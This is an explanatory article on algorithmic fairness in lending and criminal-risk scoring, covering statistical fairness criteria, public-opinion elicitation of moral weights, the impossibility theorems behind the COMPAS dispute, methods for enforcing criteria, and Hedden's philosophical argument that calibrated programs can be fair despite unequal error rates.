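# Ethical rules as statistics and public opinion as input: two ways to guide automated decisions

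## Two ways to turn an ethical rule into something a machine can apply

A decision system is a program that makes decisions about people, or ranks the options for a person who does. Banks use these programs to approve loans, and American courts use them when deciding whom to hold before trial. Employers, hospitals and welfare offices have their own. Each program applies some rule about who gets what, even if nobody wrote the rule down. For example, a program built only to maximise profit still determines who is refused a loan. People who want to choose the rule deliberately have mostly done so in two ways. Some write it as a statistical condition, such as requiring the program to make mistakes equally often for men and for women. Others ask the public, usually through a website, and convert the answers into weights, votes or written rules for the program to follow.

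### How a decision system works

A program's features are the facts about a person that it can read, such as income or past missed payments. The program uses these features to compute a score, a single number that represents how likely an outcome is, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses body mass index as an example. The features are height and weight, the score is weight divided by the square of height, and a threshold of 30 could sort people into those at risk of diabetes and the rest. This score is crude and runs too high for tall people. Programmers usually get better scores by fitting a formula to many past cases with known outcomes, so that it predicts the outcome from the features.

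The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For a lender, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. (In a court, where the "positive" is usually a prediction of crime, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have done no harm.) Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars on every repaid loan and loses 400 on every default. A loan to someone whose chance of repaying is p earns 100p − 400(1 − p) dollars on average. This is more than zero only if p is above 0.8, so the lender sets the threshold at 80 per cent.

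The objective, here profit, is the quantity the program should maximize. A constraint is a condition the program has to meet while doing so. An ethical rule can add a constraint or change what the score and the objective count. The statistical approach mostly adds constraints, and the public-opinion approach mostly changes what is counted.

### From a norm to a limit

A lender can seldom satisfy the norm "treat the groups equally" by deleting group membership from the features. *Classification* explains that many other features each correlate slightly with group membership, and together they reveal it almost as well as the deleted feature did. The statistical approach instead applies the norm to the results of the decisions.

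Imagine two groups of 600 applicants whose scores accurately give the percentage who repay. For example, 90 per cent of the people with a score of 90 repay.

| | Score 90 | Score 75 | Score 50 | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 0 | 100 | 500 (83%) |
| Group B | 300 | 120 | 180 | 450 (75%) |

The last column gives each group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome in question. With a threshold of 80, the lender approves 500 people in group A and 300 in group B and earns 40,000 dollars. Of the people who would have repaid, it refuses 10 per cent in group A (50 of 500) and 40 per cent in group B (180 of 450). These shares are the false negative rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default who get a loan, which is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

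To turn the norm into a program, the lender first picks a measurable quantity, such as the false negative rate. It then limits the difference between the two groups' rates to at most 10 percentage points. The program searches for the most profitable rule within that limit, which keeps the threshold at 80 for group A and lowers it to 75 for group B. The lender now approves another 120 people and loses an average of 25 dollars on each. Profit falls to 37,000 dollars, and group B's false negative rate falls to 20 per cent.

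Most of the ethical judgment is in choosing the quantity and the limit, and the arithmetic after that is routine. Another person could take "equally" to mean that the lender should approve the same share of each group, a condition known as demographic parity. The new rule approves 83 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, so it breaks a 10-point limit on the difference in approval rates. It would still pass a common legal benchmark, under which the lower approval rate must be at least four fifths of the higher. A third person could insist that equal treatment means one threshold for everybody, in which case the lender's original program was fair and the corrected one is not.

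Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to model a lender who profits only where at least 82 per cent of borrowers do not default. Using one threshold for all races kept 99.3 per cent of the highest possible profit. Approving the same share of reliable borrowers in every racial group kept 92.8 per cent, and approving the same share of defaulters as well kept 80.2 per cent. Demographic parity kept 69.8 per cent. Hardt and colleagues warned that a program can meet such a condition and still be unfair, or violate it and be fair. They offered the measure as a way to find cases that deserve a closer look.

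### From answers to a weight

The same lender faces a different problem when some applicants have a poor record because they fell behind during an illness or after losing a job. It must decide how much allowance to make for that. Repayment data can show how such people behave on average, but not how much leniency the lender owes them.

The lender sets up a website to ask people which applicants they would choose. Researchers call this elicitation, which means collecting people's judgments through structured questions. The usual question is a pairwise comparison. For example, there is money for one loan, and the visitor chooses between an applicant with a score of 82 and no hardship and an applicant with a score of 78 who missed payments during cancer treatment. Each visitor answers a few dozen of these questions with different score gaps. Someone who favours the second applicant when the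 gap is 4 or 7 points, but not when it is 10, behaves as if hardship were worth between 7 and 10 points. The lender then fits a preference model to each visitor's answers, here just the score plus a weight for hardship, and uses it to predict the visitor's choice between applicants the visitor never saw.

People will disagree, so the lender needs an aggregation rule to turn many preferences into one decision, and the visitors' answers don't determine which rule to use. Say five visitors have weights of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points. The average is 6 and the median is 4. An applicant with a score of 75 and a history of hardship ends up with 81 using the average, above the threshold, and 79 using the median, below it. The lender could also keep all five models and let them vote on each applicant, in which case this applicant would lose by three to two.

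Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a full chain of this kind from about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, taken from the Moral Machine, a web survey about self-driving cars. They fitted a model to each voter, merged the models into one, and used that to predict how the voters would vote on a new dilemma. The vote was only for cases where every technical way out had failed and the law gave no answer. They also warned that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Similarly, if nine visitors in ten favour the applicant with cancer, the lender learns the direction of their preference, but can learn its size only by varying the gap between the scores.

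The method also works on data much less structured than a credit score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) draws on more than 200,000 pairwise judgments by over 3,000 people in five countries. The options are texts, which a language model converts into numbers. The analysis reduces these numbers to 15 dimensions that a human can interpret and estimates preferences separately for each of 2,387 people.

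### Why both approaches arose

A programmer has to put some number in the code, and moral philosophy does not supply one. Philosophers disagree about much more basic questions than loans. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 69 per cent of the 1,636 who answered leaned towards the view that moral judgments express beliefs, which can be true or false, and 21 per cent leaned against it. They split 41 to 39 on whether a moral judgment by its nature motivates the person who makes it. On the practical side, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) observed in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that ethicists and lawyers know how to spot a moral hazard but are rarely trained to state their advice in a form engineers could program, while engineers often cannot describe what their systems do in terms ethicists could use.

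Both approaches have roots in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which proposed that a program should treat similar people similarly and made that rule precise. Someone first assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task at hand. In the simplest version, two people's chances of getting a loan may then differ by no more than the distance between them, so a distance of 0.05 allows a difference of at most 5 percentage points. Within that constraint, the lender can pursue any objective. The distances are hard to determine. Ideally they would reflect the truth about who is similar to whom, but where nobody has access to that truth, Dwork and colleagues would settle for the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and they expected a regulator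 to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

The phrase has since taken on a wider meaning. Noothigattu and colleagues quote it as though it referred to ethical principles in general, then ask how society could agree on such principles when ethicists cannot. They propose aggregating opinions without waiting for agreement. This goes well beyond the original suggestion, which covered one input to a fairness constraint and did not mention a vote.

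*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gave the public-opinion approach its slogan. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person supervises an automated system, corrects its errors and is accountable for them. This is enough when everyone wants the same thing, as with an autopilot landing a plane, but Rahwan argued that a system affecting millions of people with competing interests needs more, because the supervisor has no authority to decide whose interests come first. To put society in the loop, people would have to agree on trade-offs between values and on who benefits and who bears the burdens, and then have ways to check that the system complies. Rahwan expected this to work at the pace of public feedback on legislation, much more slowly than an operator's moment-to-moment control. Rahwan's list of trade-offs includes the one between different notions of fairness, which makes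 the choice of a statistical rule itself a question for the public.

### When the public chooses the statistic

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked people with no training in AI to make the fairness decisions an expert would normally make for a credit-rating program. In sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose which features the program should not discriminate on, picked a fairness measure for each feature, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would tolerate.

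The 26 people whose answers the researchers analysed chose differently from experts. They protected about six features each, where experts working with the same data often protect three, and 15 of them included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Twenty used different measures for different features. None chose demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most. Their limits were mostly tight. Those who wanted the decision to stay the same if only the applicant's age changed set an average limit of 6 per cent, while experts usually allow 10 or 20 per cent. The comparison is loose, though, because the 20 per cent benchmark belongs to demographic parity, which nobody had picked. Luo and colleagues also left out four of the 30 people they recruited, because those four thought fairness was about which facts the program should use to judge whether someone can afford a loan,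 and did not want to compare outcomes at all. Their view is a difficulty for anyone hoping to let the public choose among statistical rules.

People also disagree about which measure to use. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), another credit-rating study, 7 of 18 participants supported the most popular measure. Both samples are far too small to represent the public, but they show that letting people choose the statistic does not solve the aggregation problem.

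### What each kind of evidence can establish

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) measured a detention rule by the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detaining defendants. They proved that the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone, but that if detention rates must be equal across races, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each race. These results are certain given their assumptions, but the objective counts only the immediate effects of each decision, and no one can prove whether a county should give up some safety for equal rates.

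Turning an ethical principle into a rule a machine can apply takes argument, which can show people what their principle commits them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that "treat like cases alike" supports rival rules. It could require that people who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score, or that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend.

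Surveys record what their participants say they think. Awad and colleagues collect judgments made "from the comfort of an armchair", which may not match what the same people would do. The researchers think experts should make the rules. The experts should know what citizens prefer and be ready to explain any departure from it, but the survey answers should not bind anyone.

Researchers use randomized experiments to learn why people answer as they do. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans how to divide 50,000 dollars between two loan applicants. Participants who saw repayment rates of 55 and 50 per cent rated an even split as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. Those who saw 90 and 10 per cent thought the reverse. Because the researchers assigned the rates at random, they can attribute the change to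 the rates rather than to differences between the two groups.

Hardt and colleagues got their profit figures from a simulation in which they applied rules to old records and counted the results. This method can compare rules that no lender has tried, with little effort and without harming anyone, but it assumes that people would have behaved the same under every rule. *Classification* notes that this assumption often fails, for instance when a school predicts that a student will drop out, offers help, and the student stays.

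Systems in use don't have this problem, because there are records of what happened to real people. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, and the program's defenders took this as proof that it was fair. Both observations could be confirmed from the records, but the records were not enough to determine whether a different program would have satisfied both sides.

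## What mathematics shows about statistical fairness rules

No program could have exactly met both sides' definitions of fairness in the COMPAS dispute unless it predicted crime without error. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The criteria in symbols

S stands for a person's score, D for the decision and Y for the outcome. In a court, D = 1 means that the program labels a defendant high risk, and Y = 1 means that the defendant reoffends. P(D = 1 given Y = 0) is the probability that a defendant who does not reoffend is labeled high risk, which is the false positive rate. A statistical fairness criterion requires a quantity like this to be equal, or nearly equal, in every group.

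| Criterion | Must be equal in every group | Meaning in a court |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1) | The same share of each group gets the high-risk label |
| Equalised odds | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) and P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | The label falls equally often on people who will not reoffend, and equally often on people who will |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | People who will not reoffend have the same chance of escaping the label |
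| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | The label is right equally often |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every score s | People with the same score reoffend equally often |

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and a looser version, equal opportunity, which protects only people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. Predictive parity is based on the positive predictive value (PPV).

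A calibrated score can violate predictive parity once a threshold turns it into decisions. The imaginary lender's scores in the opening section were calibrated, but if the lender approves everyone with a score of 75 or more, 90 per cent of the approved applicants in group A repay and only 86 per cent in group B. The rates differ because some of group B's approved applicants have a score of exactly 75, while all of group A's have higher scores.

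All five criteria compare averages over groups. Individual fairness, the rule from Dwork and colleagues that similar people should have similar chances, compares people in pairs. A firm can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Individual fairness would rule this out, but only after someone has decided how similar any two applicants are. To check a group criterion, an auditor needs only each person's group, outcome, and score or decision, so the check works even when a company keeps its formula secret. The drawback is that two programs that work in quite different ways can leave identical records.

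### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a program assesses 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the program flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 per cent, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Will reoffend | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
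|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 300 | 200 | 200 of 500 = 40% |
| Group B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 of 800 = 10% |

The program treats the groups alike by two measures, yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a wrongful flag in group A. The same calculation works for any group of N people with base rate p. The program rightly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every right flag it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

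FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to show that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. In the example, the last two factors are the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is four times as high. The program could bring that rate down to 10 per cent by catching only 15 per cent of group A's reoffenders, but the false negative rates would then be unequal. It could also do so if 86 per cent of its flags in group A were right, but this would take far better predictions and would break predictive parity. Predictive parity and equal error rates can hold together only if base rates are equal or flags are never wrong, since a PPV of 100 per cent makes both false positive rates zero.

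Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. The first is a strict form of calibration in each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

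Suppose people who reoffend have the same average score, y, in two groups, and people who don't reoffend have the same average score, x, in both. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, the share of its members who reoffend. So p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If one group's base rate is 50 per cent, x = 1 − y. If the other's is 20 per cent, x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0. The argument applies to scores from any source, including a judge's estimates.

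Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. Suppose the program flags 60 per cent of reoffenders and 10 per cent of everyone else in both groups. It then flags 35 per cent of a group in which 50 per cent reoffend, and 20 per cent of a group in which 20 per cent reoffend. These shares can match only if the program flags reoffenders and other people at the same rate, which makes it useless. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) gave a single proof that any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration conflict when applied to scores. They noted that researchers on educational and employment tests had already found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

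Smola and Smola's main theorem is new and applies to any finite checklist of group criteria, even when base rates are equal. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction, and a program passes if that length is zero. A finite list leaves some directions unchecked, so if the groups' data differ at all, a program that passes every criterion on the list fails some other one. The theorem is a good reason not to call a program fair just because it passed ten tests. But under the theorem, any difference in the data counts as possible unfairness, and many differences are harmless. For example, men and women differ in shoe size, but that doesn't show whether a loan program is unfair. Smola and Smola also proved that well-chosen criteria reduce the largest difference that can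 remain.

The classical theorems assume a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is an amount, such as a patient's medical costs, gaps in one part of the range can cancel gaps in another, and the conflict between fairness rules can disappear. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives two conditions under which it returns. One group's share must rise or fall steadily with the outcome, and the average prediction cannot change by more than the outcome does. Under these conditions, a calibrated prediction that is also fair by both of the paper's measures must be perfect, unless group and outcome are unrelated.

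### The COMPAS dispute in numbers

Chouldechova used ProPublica's records of 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 in 2013 and 2014. Over two years, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. ProPublica counted any score above 4 as high risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had high-risk scores, according to figures repeated in davidhoze's blog post *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*. White defendants who reoffended were nearly twice as likely to have a low score as black defendants who reoffended.

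Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity. In a separate reply, Flores and colleagues showed that it was calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed both points, at least approximately, and also confirmed ProPublica's. Some critics thought the cutoff for high risk should be a score of 7, but the error rates were far apart at that cutoff too.

The identity explains most of the gap in false positive rates. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white ones, so with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the black false positive rate would still be 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Unless all its flags had been correct, COMPAS could have kept predictive parity and closed this gap only by flagging a much smaller share of black reoffenders than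 of white ones, which would have left the false negative rates unequal.

The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences are a year apart, then among people who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants, which is the 21-point gap multiplied by twelve months.

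Calibration also protects people less than Northpointe's defenders implied. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. Black and white residents of the same postal district default at the same rate, but black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. The bank scores applicants by district alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories. Its scores are perfectly calibrated by race, yet it uses them to turn away creditworthy black applicants.

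A score can also be calibrated for one division of the population but not for another. COMPAS does not take sex into account. In Broward County, about 55 per cent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65 per cent of men, according to a rewritten version of the same paper, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). Adding sex to the formula would fix the problem but would mean using a feature that many people think a court should ignore.

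### How engineers enforce a criterion

Once a court or lender has chosen a fairness criterion, its engineers can try to meet it by adjusting the training data, the training process, or the finished program's decisions.

Engineers who start with the data may resample past cases until both groups have the same base rate, or replace the features with ones that reveal less about group membership. Resampling can make a program look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data appeared to produce parity, while data from an audit study showed that a gap of about 10 per cent remained. For replacing features, Smola and Smola proved that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, carry no information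 about the outcome either. Engineers therefore have to balance how little the features reveal about group against how well they predict the outcome.

The second method adds the criterion to the training. Write θ for the numbers in the program's formula, L(θ) for its average error on past cases, gap(θ) for the difference between the two groups' false positive rates, and ε for the largest difference allowed. The problem is then:

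minimise L(θ) subject to gap(θ) ≤ ε

A standard technique combines the two parts into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(θ) + λ × (gap(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the weight given to unfairness. Training alternates between adjusting θ to make the total smaller and adjusting λ, which goes up while the gap exceeds ε and down while the gap is below it. If the process settles, λ is roughly how much the error would fall if the engineer loosened the limit by one unit. The lender in the opening section gave up 3,000 dollars to cut group B's false negative rate by 20 percentage points, so its λ was 150 dollars per point. The people who set the limit can use that figure to estimate what a slightly stricter or looser one would cost.

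The last method leaves the program unchanged and adjusts its output. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this using only the program's decision and the person's group. For each group, the engineer chooses the probability of keeping a flag and the probability of adding one to someone the program cleared. With two groups, that makes four probabilities. The error rates and the average loss depend linearly on these probabilities, so the engineer can find the best combination with linear programming.

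Enforcing equalised odds can have unattractive results. In the example with 1,000 defendants per group, group A had a false positive rate of 40 per cent and group B 10 per cent, with equal false negative rates. One way to reach equalised odds is to keep 76 per cent of group B's flags and flag a random 36 per cent of the people in that group whom the program had cleared. The program then wrongly flags 320 people in group B instead of 80 but catches no more reoffenders, and nothing changes for group A.

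If the engineer has a full score rather than just a yes or no, setting a different threshold for each group usually does less damage, and equal opportunity then needs no lottery. However, thresholds that depend on race or sex are legally risky in the United States, where courts are suspicious of explicit classification. Predictive parity can lead to stranger rules. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) shows that the most profitable rule satisfying predictive parity sometimes selects people in one group who score below a certain limit and rejects those above it.

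### One threshold, unequal error rates

Suppose doctors offer a diabetes test to everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated the effects from a health survey of about 15,000 American adults. Doctors would offer the test to 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they would offer it to 79 and 67 per cent. The rule therefore equalises neither testing rates (demographic parity) nor false positive rates, although it applies the same risk threshold to everyone.

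This problem is called infra-marginality. A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, here those with a risk of about 1.5 per cent, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold and so depends on the whole distribution of risk in the group. More Asian Americans have a risk well above 1.5 per cent, which raises their false positive rate even though no doctor treats them differently. To test 75 per cent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 per cent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans would have an unnecessary one.

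Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the rule that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare as a random number between 0 and 1 being exactly one half.

Error rates depend on who is in the group, so they can change for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagined prosecutors who start charging many more black people with minor drug offences. Most of these new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them. The number of black defendants who will not commit a violent crime goes up, while the number wrongly detained stays the same. The false positive rate therefore falls, and by that measure the system has become fairer to black defendants.

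Data from Broward County also count against Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalised odds would encourage firms to gather better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured the quality of their predictions there by AUC, the probability that a random reoffender has a higher score than a random person who does not reoffend. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Their predictions of violent crime had an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer information about black defendants did not explain the difference in false positive rates. When they deliberately worsened the predictions for black defendants by lumping high-risk and low-risk people together, the false positive rates became equal only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57.

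### When equality makes everyone worse off

In the lender's case, strict equality can hurt people. The 10-point limit left a false negative rate of 10 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Suppose a regulator now demands no gap. The lender could close it by approving 90 more applicants in group B, but the next in line have a score of 50, and those loans would lose an average of 150 dollars each, or 13,500 dollars in total. The lender could instead use a lottery to refuse about 56 of group A's applicants with a score of 90, which would cost about 2,800 dollars in lost profit. A program that maximises profit under the strict rule will pick the lottery, which denies loans to fifty reliable borrowers in group A without helping anyone in group B.

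Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem in the Broward County data. They assumed that a court should detain anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to set thresholds of 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but black defendants had the higher false positive rate, so their threshold has to rise, and the paper later describes the white threshold as too strict.) The court would detain white defendants it considers safe enough to release, and it would release some black defendants it considers dangerous. If most violence happens within communities, black neighbourhoods would bear most of the harm from those releases.

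The 2023 version generalises these cases in a theorem. A policy is Pareto dominated if another available policy is better by every measure the decision-makers care about. In a simulation, a college can admit 250,000 of one million hypothetical applicants. Its admissions committee wants both a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagree about how to balance the two. Every policy that satisfied a version of equalised odds based on who would graduate if admitted was dominated. For each one, another policy would have admitted a better-prepared class with more students from the disadvantaged group.

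An efficient policy for two groups sets one threshold for each group. The number of places imposes one condition on the two thresholds, and demographic parity adds a second, so a solution can exist. Equalised odds adds two conditions, making three in total, which two thresholds can satisfy only by coincidence. The theorem therefore covers equalised odds, but not demographic parity or equal false positive rates alone. Either of those can be efficient if the decision-makers happen to want the balance it produces.

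Causal criteria fare worse. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission in another group, allowing for everything that would have changed as a result, such as schooling and test scores. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that under mild conditions a college can achieve this only by giving every applicant the same chance. Suppose an applicant has the best chance of admission. Had this applicant belonged to the other group, he or she might have had any test score, so the applicant's chance must equal an average of the chances of everyone in that group. Since none of those chances is higher than the applicant's, they must all equal it. The same argument, starting from a member of the other group, shows that everyone in the applicant's own group also has that chance.

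These results assume that the decision-makers know the true risks and have already listed everything they value, and that the list does not include equality between the groups. Someone who values equal error rates for their own sake can accept every theorem and still want the constraint, but the people it is meant to help may be among those it makes worse off.

### How much room approximate equality leaves

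Few regulators would require rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, but they left open how close "approximately" has to be. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that tolerating modest differences between groups often makes it possible to satisfy fairness rules that conflict when exact equality is required.

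Researchers first considered false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If base rates differ between groups by 20 percentage points and each of the three measures may differ by up to 5 points, their formula implies that three quarters of all combinations of error rates are permissible. They had no formula for the case where predictive parity replaces accuracy, so they used a computer to count solutions on a grid of whole percentages. Exact equality allowed 3,640 solutions, all with equal base rates, while a tolerance of 10 points allowed 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, solutions were plentiful as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

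In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rates of black and white defendants differ by 12 points, and the identity allows the gaps in the other three measures to be no more than 5 points each. For example, if the program's flags were right 66 per cent of the time for black defendants and 61 per cent for white ones, and it missed 45 per cent of black reoffenders and 40 per cent of white ones, the false positive rates would be 29 and 25 per cent. The identity does not show whether anyone could predict crime well enough to reach those numbers.

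Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that approximately satisfy all three criteria. In Taiwanese loan records, where the groups were men and women, such selections existed however many people the lender picked. None existed in results from a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. The search used the true outcomes, which no program has in advance, so a successful search shows only that a fair selection exists.

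Results from working methods are more encouraging. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure that adjusts a finished program to come as close as possible to meeting demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, and reports little loss of performance. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports that fairness could be improved with almost no loss of accuracy in several problems where an agency had to decide who would receive limited help. This second result does not show that rival fairness criteria can be met together.

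Another option is to apply different criteria to different parts of the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when a calibrated score can support decisions with equal error rates. Under those conditions, a court could give judges scores that mean the same thing for everyone and still equalise error rates. The paper also describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to commit a crime partly in response to the detention rule. If the evidence about individuals is equally informative in both groups, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates. Both results depend on conditions that a real court may not meet.

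How reassuring the approximate results are also depends on whether one measures the gap between groups as a difference or as a ratio. Take the two groups with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent again, and suppose that 90 per cent of the program's flags are right instead of 60. The false positive rates fall from 40 and 10 per cent to 6.7 and 1.7 per cent, which are only 5 points apart and close enough for Bell and colleagues. But the rate in group A is still four times the rate in group B, and this ratio stays the same at any PPV below 100 per cent, as long as the groups have equal PPVs and equal false negative rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures unfairness by such ratios, and a regulator who did the same would see no improvement.

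## Philosophical arguments over whether equal statistics mean fair treatment

The conflicts between statistical criteria matter only if fairness requires those criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that a program can violate every common criterion except calibration within groups and still treat everyone fairly.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden imagines that people are randomly given weighted coins and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, a program uses the label as the person's score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the rooms. No other method can be expected to do better, and nobody seems to have grounds to complain that the program treated them worse because of their room.

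In Hedden's numerical version, the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply. In room A, for instance, nine of the twelve coins labelled 0.75 land heads, as does one of the eight labelled 0.125.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
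| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The program breaks ten of the eleven criteria Hedden collected, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It does so because of infra-marginality, as the coins in room A are easier to call than those in room B, which are close to even. Unequal base rates are not the cause, because half the coins in each room land heads.

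A single fair program that breaks a criterion proves that fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden also thinks this program is perfectly fair, so that breaking the criteria is not even a small unfairness outweighed by something else. The argument does not depend on coins. If a perfectly calibrated program predicts reoffending and the defendants are sorted into two rooms at random, its error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up where. Injustice may have contributed to the defendants' risk factors, but the program is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

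Hedden's defence of calibration is more tentative. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent risk in one group and 50 per cent in another, a judge would have to read it differently depending on the defendant's group. But suppose the coins have no labels, and we know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Then the only calibrated scores are based on the room, so fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to groups, and Hedden would give up blindness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu objects that no imperfect score is calibrated for every possible group. For example, of the twelve people in room A with 0.75 coins, the nine whose coins land heads could be put in one group and the three whose coins land tails in another. Anyone who defends calibration therefore has to decide which groups count.

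### Rooms and races

Hedden accepts that race is different from room membership. Societies have oppressed people because of their race, and race affects which risk factors a person has. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) reply in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that, because of this difference, the coin case refutes only the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups. Error rates may still have to be equal between groups that matter socially. This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't explain why equal error rates should matter for those groups.

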